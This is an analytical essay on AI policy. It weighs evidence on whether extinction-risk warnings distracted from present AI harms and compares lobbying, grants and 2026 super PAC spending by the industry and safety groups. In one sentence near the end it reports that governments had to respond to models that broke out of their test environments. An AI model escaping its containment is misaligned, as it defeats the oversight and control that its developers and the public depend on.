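Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of the claim about attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. All were in the United States except 1,500 people in Britain, who took part in the second experiment.

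Participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter if they happened. Only the third experiment used all three measures.

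The table shows how extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
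| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The notes on significance are corrected for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance and a few would probably have looked significant by luck. The fall of 0.42 in May is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in June. In February, extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

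This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but it is much weaker evidence about politicians. Participants could rate both dangers highly, while a committee chair with time for only one hearing has to choose a subject. The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines on people who had already seen a year of such coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post by a writer worried about extinction, claims too much when it cites the study to say that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

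*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. It also concluded that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. Two of its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists focused on AI safety, so they had no obvious reason to play down the appeal of their movement's main message.

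Google searches are a rougher measure of attention in 2023 itself. After the spring warnings, searches for "AI ethics" were about one standard deviation higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, and searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher. Both could have risen because more people were interested in AI. In a statistical model meant to remove this effect, interest in extinction risk went with slightly fewer searches for copyright and more for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most of the model's other estimates are close to zero. The model assumes that no hidden cause drove both kinds of search, which is doubtful in a year with so much AI news.

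Bender and Meredith Whittaker, two of the best-known critics of extinction talk, also gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the spring warnings. Journalists covering an argument need someone from each side, so the warnings may have given their critics a larger audience.

Hoes and Gilardi cite Roe and Perkins, who studied British headlines about ChatGPT and observed that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. Such coverage could make the tone of AI news more frightening without reducing the number of articles about discrimination.

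### What governments worked on

President Biden's October order is a useful test because officials drafted it after both public letters. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in it. Only 23, or 15 per cent, concerned safety testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another 21 were about recruiting AI specialists into government. Equity and civil rights was also among the subjects with the most requirements.

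The deadlines were less evenly spread. Ninety per cent of the requirements in the safety section had one, compared with 64 per cent in the civil rights section and half in the sections on workers and privacy. Stanford's researchers had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out the requirements of earlier AI orders, or at least to do so verifiably, when those requirements had deadlines. Some of the difference reflects the work itself, since testing guidelines can be finished but enforcing civil rights law is ongoing. Biden's order covered present harms but gave agencies more freedom to put off dealing with them.

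Some leading critics liked the order. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The AI Now Institute later described it as one of the bright spots of a poor period, because it created ways to hold agencies accountable for the AI they bought and used.

The EU's AI Act gives even more space to present harms. Its chapter on general-purpose models takes up six of 113 articles. The Act also bans social scoring and most emotion recognition at work, and regulates AI used in hiring, credit, education, policing and migration. EU negotiators spent much of late 2023 arguing about foundation models, but the rules on these other uses stayed in the Act.

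The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, so the timetable now favours the chapter on general-purpose models. That delay is hard to blame on extinction warnings. In 2025, the AI Now Institute linked Europe's drift towards deregulation to electoral gains by the right, a growing focus on security, and pressure from the Trump administration.

Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and liability for AI-generated content. None became law that year, and neither did Blumenthal and Hawley's proposed licensing plan. If fear of extinction had crowded out the other bills, proposals to address that fear might have made more progress. Debate about extinction could still have taken up legislators' time without producing a law, but nobody has identified a present-harms bill that stalled for this reason.

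More ordinary causes of slow action on present harms are easier to find. *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy*, an October 2023 briefing from the law firm Covington, described officials scrambling to learn about the technology while they wrote bills to address it. The Center for American Progress' *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* noted that legislation can take years to draft and pass, and urged agencies to use the powers they already had.

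*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Rathinam, 2025) examined 147 AI-related laws enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most were provisions of annual defence bills and applied to national security. National security is more likely than extinction to have taken up Congress's limited capacity, although defence provisions also have an advantage because Congress passes a defence bill every year.

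Senators did not obviously spend more time on extinction than on present harms either. Schumer devoted only one of his nine forums to "doomsday scenarios", and even at the July hearing most of Blumenthal's colleagues asked about more immediate problems.

The Bletchley summit is the clearest evidence for the critics' view. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophic risk, while the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to dealing with present harms. That was reasonable only if those processes got comparable political attention, and the groups that protested against the guest list did not believe they would. Vice President Kamala Harris said in a London speech that week that both existential threats and threats "currently causing harm" demanded action.

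A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe. The article also argues that neither those who warn of extinction nor those who focus on present harms have a good account of how AI harms people in poorer countries.

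### Whether the warnings suited the companies

Loi and colleagues explain why a company might welcome talk of extinction. The company keeps its profits if its AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if AI destroys humanity. Executives can therefore appear responsible by warning about extinction at no cost to their present business, whereas a rule on biased hiring software would cost them money next year.

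The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that frightening predictions work as advertising. It argues that they make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage people to adopt them, and feed the idea of an arms race with China. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, treating the extinction thesis mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance and concentrated computing power.

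*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the advertising argument into two claims, that extinction talk increases hype and investment, and that the extra hype distracts people from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the alarm, which is a simpler explanation than the first claim. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first, because a company that attracts more investment may also attract more scrutiny of what it sells.

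Loi and colleagues also overlook that fear of catastrophe can lead to binding rules long before anyone finds out whether the danger was real. Much of the industry fought California's SB 1047, which would have imposed such rules if Governor Newsom had not vetoed it. The AI Now Institute cites this opposition as proof that the companies' support for regulation in 2023 was shallow, noting that Altman told Congress that regulation was essential and within 15 months was lobbying against what the institute considered a minor safety provision. But the opposition also shows that the companies did not consider the safety movement's proposals harmless.

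Some executives sided with the critics. Nick Clegg of Meta warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges", and Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere called debates about extinction distractions. In *Existential Risk*, Andrew Ng, who invests in AI companies, suggested that worrying about doomsday takes regulators' time away from privacy, transparency and antitrust. By 2026, political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were attacking safety advocates as "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Leading the Future, an industry group that pushes for lighter regulation, has raised more than $100 million, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

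The critics' case is stronger for 2023 than for the years since. Many of the commitments AI companies made that year were voluntary, and the companies got meetings with heads of government because of their warnings. As the AI Now Institute points out, government testing institutes then worked closely with the companies they tested.

### Whether the money was lopsided

AI safety nonprofits did receive more money than groups working on present harms. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of the main American funders of work on present harms, awarded a total of about $3.3 million to three leading groups: the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People. The awards cover two or three years. Horizon alone received $11.8 million from Good Ventures that year.

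An imbalance doesn't by itself show that money was diverted from work on present harms. Ford had been giving the Algorithmic Justice League about $114,000 a year under a five-year grant, and in August 2023 it awarded the group about $443,000 a year for three years. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Not every source of money grew, since the 2023 awards don't include a renewal of MacArthur's 2021 grant to DAIR, which was worth $1 million over two years. In November ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public, but didn't say over how many years.

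The 2023 figures make it unlikely that the warnings caused an immediate loss of funds, but they could miss a later decline because foundations take months to approve grants. Moskovitz's money would count as diverted only if he had been willing to spend it on work against algorithmic discrimination instead, and nothing suggests that he was.

Loi and colleagues focus more on what the money bought. They describe the Open Philanthropy fellow in Senator Heinrich's office as a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich and the other hosts of the AI forums invited far more civil rights groups and unions than safety nonprofits.

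### Remedies for both kinds of harm

Safety advocates reply that much of the disagreement is unnecessary, because an outside audit can check a model for both racial bias and dangerous knowledge of biology. Incident reports, documentation and legal liability can also serve both purposes. The Stochastic Parrots researchers partly accepted this in their reply to the pause letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they supported some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

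*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. Loi and colleagues describe how this might happen if human rights violations weaken democracies, which then fail to cooperate and cannot deal with a threat to everyone. They complain that longtermists neglect this path because it is harder to model than a machine that escapes control.

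Their main answer to the advocates is about priorities. Shared remedies work until a government has to choose, and then, they argue, longtermist arithmetic always chooses extinction. Suppose one policy would save 100,000 lives for certain, and another would reduce the chance of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the second policy saves

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 8{,}000$$

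lives on average, so the first is better. If 10 trillion future people count equally, the second policy is worth 10 million lives and wins easily. A large enough future can outweigh any present injustice, and the one-in-a-million figure is someone's judgement rather than a measured frequency.

This is a serious objection to longtermism, but many people who fear extinction do not base their case on the 10 trillion. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent if AI reaches human-level intelligence. Anyone who believes that figure has enough reason to worry about people alive today. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

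The two camps disagree less about how to divide attention than about the size of the danger. If the risk of extinction is negligible, any hearing on it wastes time, but if the risk is 5 per cent, devoting one forum in nine to it looks modest. Bender and Hanna's argument depended partly on their view that language models cannot reason. That view now looks much weaker, and governments have since had to respond to models that broke out of their test environments.

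In practice, some remedies also address only one camp's concerns. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the largest models but not the software a landlord uses to reject tenants, which needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power.

### Allies against federal preemption

A few people tried to bring the two sides together in 2023. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported that Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement on AI's harms. Alondra Nelson, who had recently left the Biden administration, shared the statement with a message from her working group that both present harms and uncertain future risks needed urgent attention.

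A common opponent did more to bring the two camps together in 2025, when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI by adding a moratorium to a large spending bill. Critics included 17 Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours AI regulation, celebrated when Congress dropped the moratorium. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute welcomed a "much broader and more diverse coalition" in the institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*.

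Extinction hardly came up in the fight over the AI moratorium. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, written by someone who fears extinction, concedes that the winning side barely mentioned catastrophic risk, though the author presumes it mattered in the background. The safety movement benefited from a campaign about child protection and states' rights, which is nearly the opposite of the charge that extinction warnings crowded out present harms.

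A second attempt at preemption failed in December 2025. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* lists child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders among the attempt's opponents. By April 2026, labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration with the Future of Life Institute calling for human control of AI and accountability for AI companies.

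Kak had warned that it was easy to agree on "what we don't want". Unions and safety groups could oppose a moratorium without agreeing on licences, export controls or the chance of extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who is worried about superintelligence, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in his own movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies". The movement's critics had been making that complaint since 2023.

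Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for fairness and accountability, now makes a different version of the argument that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money pouring into the opposing camps has polarised the field, so politicians treat AI safety as a cause to embrace or resist. She thinks this weakens their response just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

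## How the spending compared with the AI industry's

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times the $2.66 million that Horizon spent in its first year. The lobbying figure comes from Lazzaro, who also relayed Politico's charge about the fellows. Most critics in 2023 measured only the safety side's money, though Hickok blames money on both sides for polarising the debate.

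That ratio is weak evidence against claims of "outsized" influence because it compares two different kinds of spending. The $69 million covers every issue the five companies lobbied on, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Horizon's budget paid for staff, training and fellows, not lobbying.

### Registered lobbying in 2023

Lobbying disclosures allow a fairer comparison because companies and nonprofits file them under the same law. In the table, the large companies' spending figures come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025), and their numbers of lobbyists come from *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, a study by Cheng and Tanglis (2024) for the consumer group Public Citizen. The laboratories' spending figures come from *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025), and their numbers of lobbyists come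 from *AI Lobby Expands*, a newsletter item.

| Organisation | Federal lobbying in 2023, all issues | Lobbyists who worked on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | 29 or fewer |
| Amazon | $17.8 million | 35 |
| Google | $12 million | 29 or fewer |
| Apple | $9.6 million | 29 or fewer |
| Microsoft | $9 million | 60 |
| **Five large companies** | **$67.7 million** | |
| Anthropic | $280,000 | 3 (outside lobbyists only) |
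| OpenAI | $260,000 | 3 |
| Cohere | $70,000 | No figure |
| **Three AI laboratories** | **$610,000** | |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $80,000 | No figure |
| Center for AI Policy | No separate figure for 2023 | 2 |

Cheng and Tanglis list only the ten clients with the most AI lobbyists. The tenth had 29, so Meta, Google and Apple, which are not on the list, each had at most 29.

The five large companies spent about 850 times as much as the Action Fund, which spent $80,000. That figure understates total spending by safety nonprofits because it leaves out the Center for AI Policy, which registered in November, and the American Security Fund. But even if the true total were ten times higher, the five companies would still have spent about 85 times as much as the nonprofits.

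The gap between the nonprofits and the AI laboratories was much smaller. According to OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall*, OpenAI reported no lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, so its $260,000 for the year seems to belong to the last quarter. The Action Fund registered in September, which means OpenAI outspent it by about three to one over a similar period. The Action Fund had two employees and total expenses of $139,139 for the year, according to Cause IQ.

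The laboratories and the nonprofits sometimes wanted the same things. Anthropic lobbied for more money for NIST, which Matheny and Bourgon also requested.

### How much of the lobbying concerned AI

Lobbying reports don't show how much of the $67.7 million was spent on AI. Lobbyists report one total per client each quarter, and the law lets them round it to the nearest $10,000, according to ProPublica. If 5 per cent of the five companies' lobbying money went to AI, they spent $3.4 million on it, or 42 times the Action Fund's total. If 1 per cent did, they spent about $680,000, or more than eight times the Action Fund's total. The Action Fund would have matched them only if they spent less than one dollar in 800 of their lobbying money on AI.

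That is very unlikely, because Microsoft alone lobbied on at least 12 AI bills in the first nine months of the year. Google lobbied on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. OpenSecrets also found that the organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent a combined $957 million, but that sum again covers all their issues, so it is nearly useless as a measure of AI lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* later gave a closer estimate, calculating that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

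Counting lobbyists avoids some of these problems. Cheng and Tanglis found that 566 organisations hired 2,136 people to lobby on AI and related subjects, such as self-driving cars, in 2023. Because many lobbyists had several clients, there were 3,410 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, up from 1,552 the year before. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 85 per cent of the pairings. Technology companies had 699 and advocacy groups had 425, but few of those advocacy groups were AI safety nonprofits. The biggest non-corporate employers of AI lobbyists included the pensioners' group AARP and the union federation AFL-CIO.

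More of these lobbyists lobbied the White House than any federal agency. The number lobbying the White House rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth, when Biden signed his executive order on AI. So RAND's researchers were advising officials who were also hearing from hundreds of corporate lobbyists.

These headcounts exaggerate the industry's effort, because someone who mentions AI once in a filing counts as much as someone who works on nothing else. Two congressional aides told TIME that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that everyone now wanted to talk about AI (Henshall 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, reposted by Espiritdescali). Visa and the drug company GSK were among the companies that began to list AI in their disclosures.

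One aide had noticed "all these AI safety lobby groups" appearing but thought the technology companies were by far the best at lobbying, because they could afford to hire people with more experience and better contacts. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute guessed that large technology companies spent five to ten times as much as civil society, including universities. His estimate is far below the ratios in the disclosures, partly because he counted many more groups.

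### Grants and fellows beside the lobbying figures

The nonprofits' spending looks much larger if the comparison includes grants. Open Philanthropy's policy grants for 2023 totaled about $31 million, mostly for Horizon and RAND.

| Safety money counted | Industry money counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action Fund's lobbying, $80,000 | Five large companies' lobbying, $67.7 million | Industry spent about 850 times as much |
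| Action Fund's lobbying, $80,000 | Three laboratories' lobbying, $610,000 | Industry spent about 8 times as much |
| Open Philanthropy's policy grants, $31 million | Five large companies' lobbying, $67.7 million | Industry spent about twice as much |
| Open Philanthropy's policy grants, $31 million | Three laboratories' lobbying, $610,000 | Open Philanthropy spent about 50 times as much |

The last row is the best evidence for the critics. In 2023, one funder put far more into AI policy work than the three laboratories together spent on lobbying, and most of that money paid for the kind of help that congressional offices lacked. Part of RAND's share went to work on other technologies, but excluding that part would not change the comparison much.

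However, the last two rows compare nearly all of the AI safety side's policy spending with a narrow part of the industry's. Companies also employ policy researchers, give money to think tanks and fund trade associations, and American law does not require them to publish a total. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, spent another $2.7 million on lobbying in 2023. Without figures for the companies' donations to think tanks, nobody can say which side gave think tanks more.

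Some industry spending that looks like education never enters the lobbying totals. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that in May 2026 a nonprofit tied to the same trade association flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of briefings and dinners with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Several worked for the offices and committees that will decide what happens to AI legislation. Four days after they returned, two House members published a draft bill that would stop states from adopting new AI rules for three years, as the association wanted, and require large developers to undergo independent safety audits twice a year. The timing does not show that the trip changed the 269-page draft, which must have taken much longer than four days to write.

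Krovi, an Action Fund lobbyist, told the Associated Press that companies build trust with lawmakers and their staff by offering to answer technical questions without asking for a vote on any bill. He called this "incredibly powerful" in the version of the story that ABC News published. Critics made much the same point about Horizon's fellows.

The two sides were closer in number of fellows than in dollars spent. According to Lazzaro, Open Philanthropy's fellows worked in six congressional offices. The AAAS programme, which technology companies partly funded, had six AI fellows, and two senators had fellows from both groups.

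The nonprofits' spending on lobbying in 2023 was tiny compared with the industry's, so "outsized" is a poor description of it. The word reasonably describes Open Philanthropy's place in the small market for independent expertise on advanced AI, because few other donors were spending much there.

### Sacks and "propaganda money"

In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires had reshaped the American debate about AI. According to Roytburg, Sacks's evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

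The poll doesn't support that conclusion. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. Sacks would have needed to show that American opinion worsened after the money arrived, or that it was worse among people the campaigns had reached.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Those worries are common, but most voters in the AI Policy Institute's first poll also thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Donors may have helped spread that fear, but films and the AI companies' chief executives had spread it too.

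Open Philanthropy told Fortune that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed unprecedented risks, and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. It described its grants as support for "thoughtful nonpartisan work". This answers the suggestion that the organisation is hostile to technology, but not the question of whether its grants changed public opinion.

### The Bull Moose Project's $5.9 billion

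In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a much larger figure. It said a "tight network of donors" around Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. The New York Post reported the figures, and the blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes and criticises the Post's story.

Bull Moose's $5.9 billion looks like the donors' giving to every cause, including ones such as vitamin A supplements for children, and cannot be what they spent on AI policy. Estimates of AI safety giving by Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried add up to about $920 million, including technical research. Open Philanthropy alone was giving away more than $750 million a year by 2023, mostly for other causes, and eight years at that rate would come to $6 billion. The $37.8 billion is money donors have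 promised but not yet given, and much of it may also go to other causes.

A third figure in the report, $611 million, is more directly related to politics. It combines donations to candidates, to political groups that do not disclose their donors, and to AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. The Post reports that 99.8 per cent of the candidates were Democrats. That percentage covers only the candidates, so it does not show that nearly all of the $611 million went to one party. If the percentage is right, it casts some doubt on Open Philanthropy's use of the word "nonpartisan". But donors' personal gifts to candidates are separate from a foundation's grants, and Horizon has placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats.

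The publisher, the Bull Moose Project, shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, who accused "doomers" of ignoring the race with China, but it didn't explain who funds his group, Build American AI. The group belongs to Leading the Future, a political network funded largely by investors in OpenAI. If paying to change public opinion about AI makes something propaganda, the term applies to both sides. Build American AI has announced a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and a marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI.

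Accusations of hidden coordination continued in October 2026, when the Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown (Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*). By then, though, much of the political spending was public.

### The 2026 elections

Both camps had turned to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Public First formed to oppose it. Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit in the Public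 First network in February 2026.

The table shows the main groups' spending. Most of the figures come from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, a June NPR report, and Meta's figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

| Group | Main known funders | What it wants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman | National AI rules and few limits on developers | $23.5 million on races by June |
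| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards; no federal freeze on state laws without them | $16.6 million on congressional races by June |
| Meta's super PACs | Meta | State politicians friendly to the industry | $65 million for state elections |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Election of Alex Bores | Nearly $2 million by June |

Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored the state's RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. An analysis of campaign records in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), put the primary spending of Public First and Leading the Future at a combined $50.7 million. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against Bores. He lost in June, but said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

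Molly White, who researches the technology industry, told NPR before the vote that one junior congressman would have little effect on AI law. She saw the spending mainly as a warning to other candidates, and expected whichever side won to use the result as a threat.

The warning was less effective by the autumn. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had reported $34 million in cash. Hashim and Irwin concluded that the safety groups had become the major funders. Curi (2026) described the same shift in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

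Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First, which had an interest in saying so, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million and won the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Candidates lose for many reasons, so these results don't show that voters were rejecting a position on AI.

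Some of this money is easier to trace than the grants and fellowships of 2023 because super PACs must report their donors. But Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this breaks disclosure rules. Public First's nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and the public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it.

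In 2023, Open Philanthropy's policy money went mostly to research, training and salaries. The fellowships have continued, but the main change since then is that the largest new sums go to advertisements about candidates. Formal lobbying has grown too. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on it in the first quarter of 2026, more than five times its total for 2023, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Tanglis and O'Grady found in *Generative Influence* (2026) that 26 per cent of federal lobbyists worked on AI at least once in 2025, up from 17 per cent in 2023.

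Comparing safety nonprofits' spending with the AI industry's no longer works well, because an AI company now funds part of the safety side. Anthropic's single gift to Public First was 250 times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2023. White told NPR that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Safety philanthropy may soon depend even more on the industry. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of donations depended on two AI companies' stock market listings.

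## How much of the 2023 outcomes the advocacy explains

Spending is a poor guide to who wins a policy fight. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues that a random sample of Washington lobbyists worked on between 1999 and 2002. Sixty per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The better-resourced side won between 45 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on which resource the researchers counted.

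Baumgartner and colleagues give two reasons. Lobbying is competitive, so when one side gathers money and allies, its opponents usually do the same. Rich organisations also often join forces with poor ones, so they win or lose together. Allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs and senior department officials, helped more than money did. Allies at the very top made no consistent difference, partly because both sides often had them.

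These findings apply better to the Senate than to President Biden's executive order, because the sample probably undercounts matters that agencies settle without Congress. The sample also contains only issues that already had lobbyists, so a study of this kind would miss most of the effect of Open Philanthropy's early funding for work on AI risk, which began in 2015, long before there was a bill to lobby on.

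### Three ways to measure influence

An advocate has influence if the outcome would have been different without them. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes three ways to measure that influence, each with a known flaw.

Process tracing uses documents and interviews to follow a decision from a group's request to the official's response and the final text. It tends to understate influence, because a researcher who finds no record of a step that happened in a private meeting may conclude that nothing happened. It is also unclear how much influence is enough to count. Dür gives the example of an oil companies' forum that opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and got its way. The researcher who studied the case still judged the forum not particularly influential, because its influence "only touched upon technical questions". By that standard, RAND would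 have had little influence on Biden's order even if it supplied the reporting threshold.

Another method is to compare a group's requests with the final text. This can detect secret lobbying, since successful lobbying should affect the text wherever it took place. But it tends to overstate influence, because a group can get what it wanted for reasons unrelated to its lobbying. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities to examine whether some groups may reach their goals while hardly lobbying. Text matching can also miss a group's success in preventing a worse outcome. The Future of Life Institute got only part of what it wanted from the EU, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy were pressing for no binding rules on foundation models.

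Researchers can also ask groups, their rivals or outside experts who was influential. This method covers every kind of lobbying, but it measures only perceived influence. Dür found that nonprofits and business lobbyists working on European trade policy each complained about the other's power.

*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) compared perceived influence with policy results, using a survey of 312 organisations and other participants in Swiss energy policy. Participants with bigger political budgets were seen as more influential, both by themselves and by others, but policy matched their stated preferences less often. One survey of Swiss energy policy doesn't show that the same is true of AI policy, but it is a reason to distrust arguments that infer the safety groups' influence from the size of their grants.

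### Five tests for the 2023 decisions

Dür recommends combining methods, since process tracing errs on the low side and text matching on the high side. For the decisions of 2023, that suggests five tests:

- **Access:** the group reached the people who made the decision.
- **Earlier request:** it asked for the measure before they decided.
- **Match:** the final text resembles the request.
- **Insider testimony:** someone who took part says the group made a difference.
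- **Weak rivals:** other causes do not explain the result well.

The last test is the hardest to pass and the most informative. Hundreds of organisations had access to officials in 2023 and asked them for something.

| Decision | Access | Earlier request | Match | Insider testimony | Weak rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order's reporting rule | Yes: RAND advised officials | Yes: June and September | Strong on the threshold and on computing clusters | Partial: RAND confirms giving technical help | Partial: rivals explain a safety rule, but not the exact threshold |
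| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Yes: an outside-funded fellow and sympathetic witnesses | Yes, but OpenAI and Microsoft asked too | Partial: licences, alongside lawsuits and rules on facial recognition | None | No: Altman had already proposed licences to the senators |
| British taskforce's turn to safety | Partial: much better after the turn | Partial: general warnings | Partial: a new focus on extreme risks | Partial: a disputed date | No: company heads and Sunak's own ambitions |
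| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes: years of open lobbying | Yes: draft articles in 2022 | Mixed: duties on developers, but no outside certification | Partial: praise for expertise, not credit for a clause | No: Parliament and rights groups wanted similar duties |
| Senate roadmap | Yes: fellows and forum seats | Yes | Weak: funding, but no licences | None | No: companies also wanted more money for NIST |

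The US reporting rule has the strongest case for influence, mainly because the threshold in the order, 10²⁶ operations, matches RAND's figure. Suppose someone starts at even odds that RAND supplied the threshold, and thinks officials working without RAND would have been equally likely to choose 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. The match should then move that person to three to one that RAND supplied it. A match on a general idea, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, is much weaker evidence because officials would probably have included it anyway.

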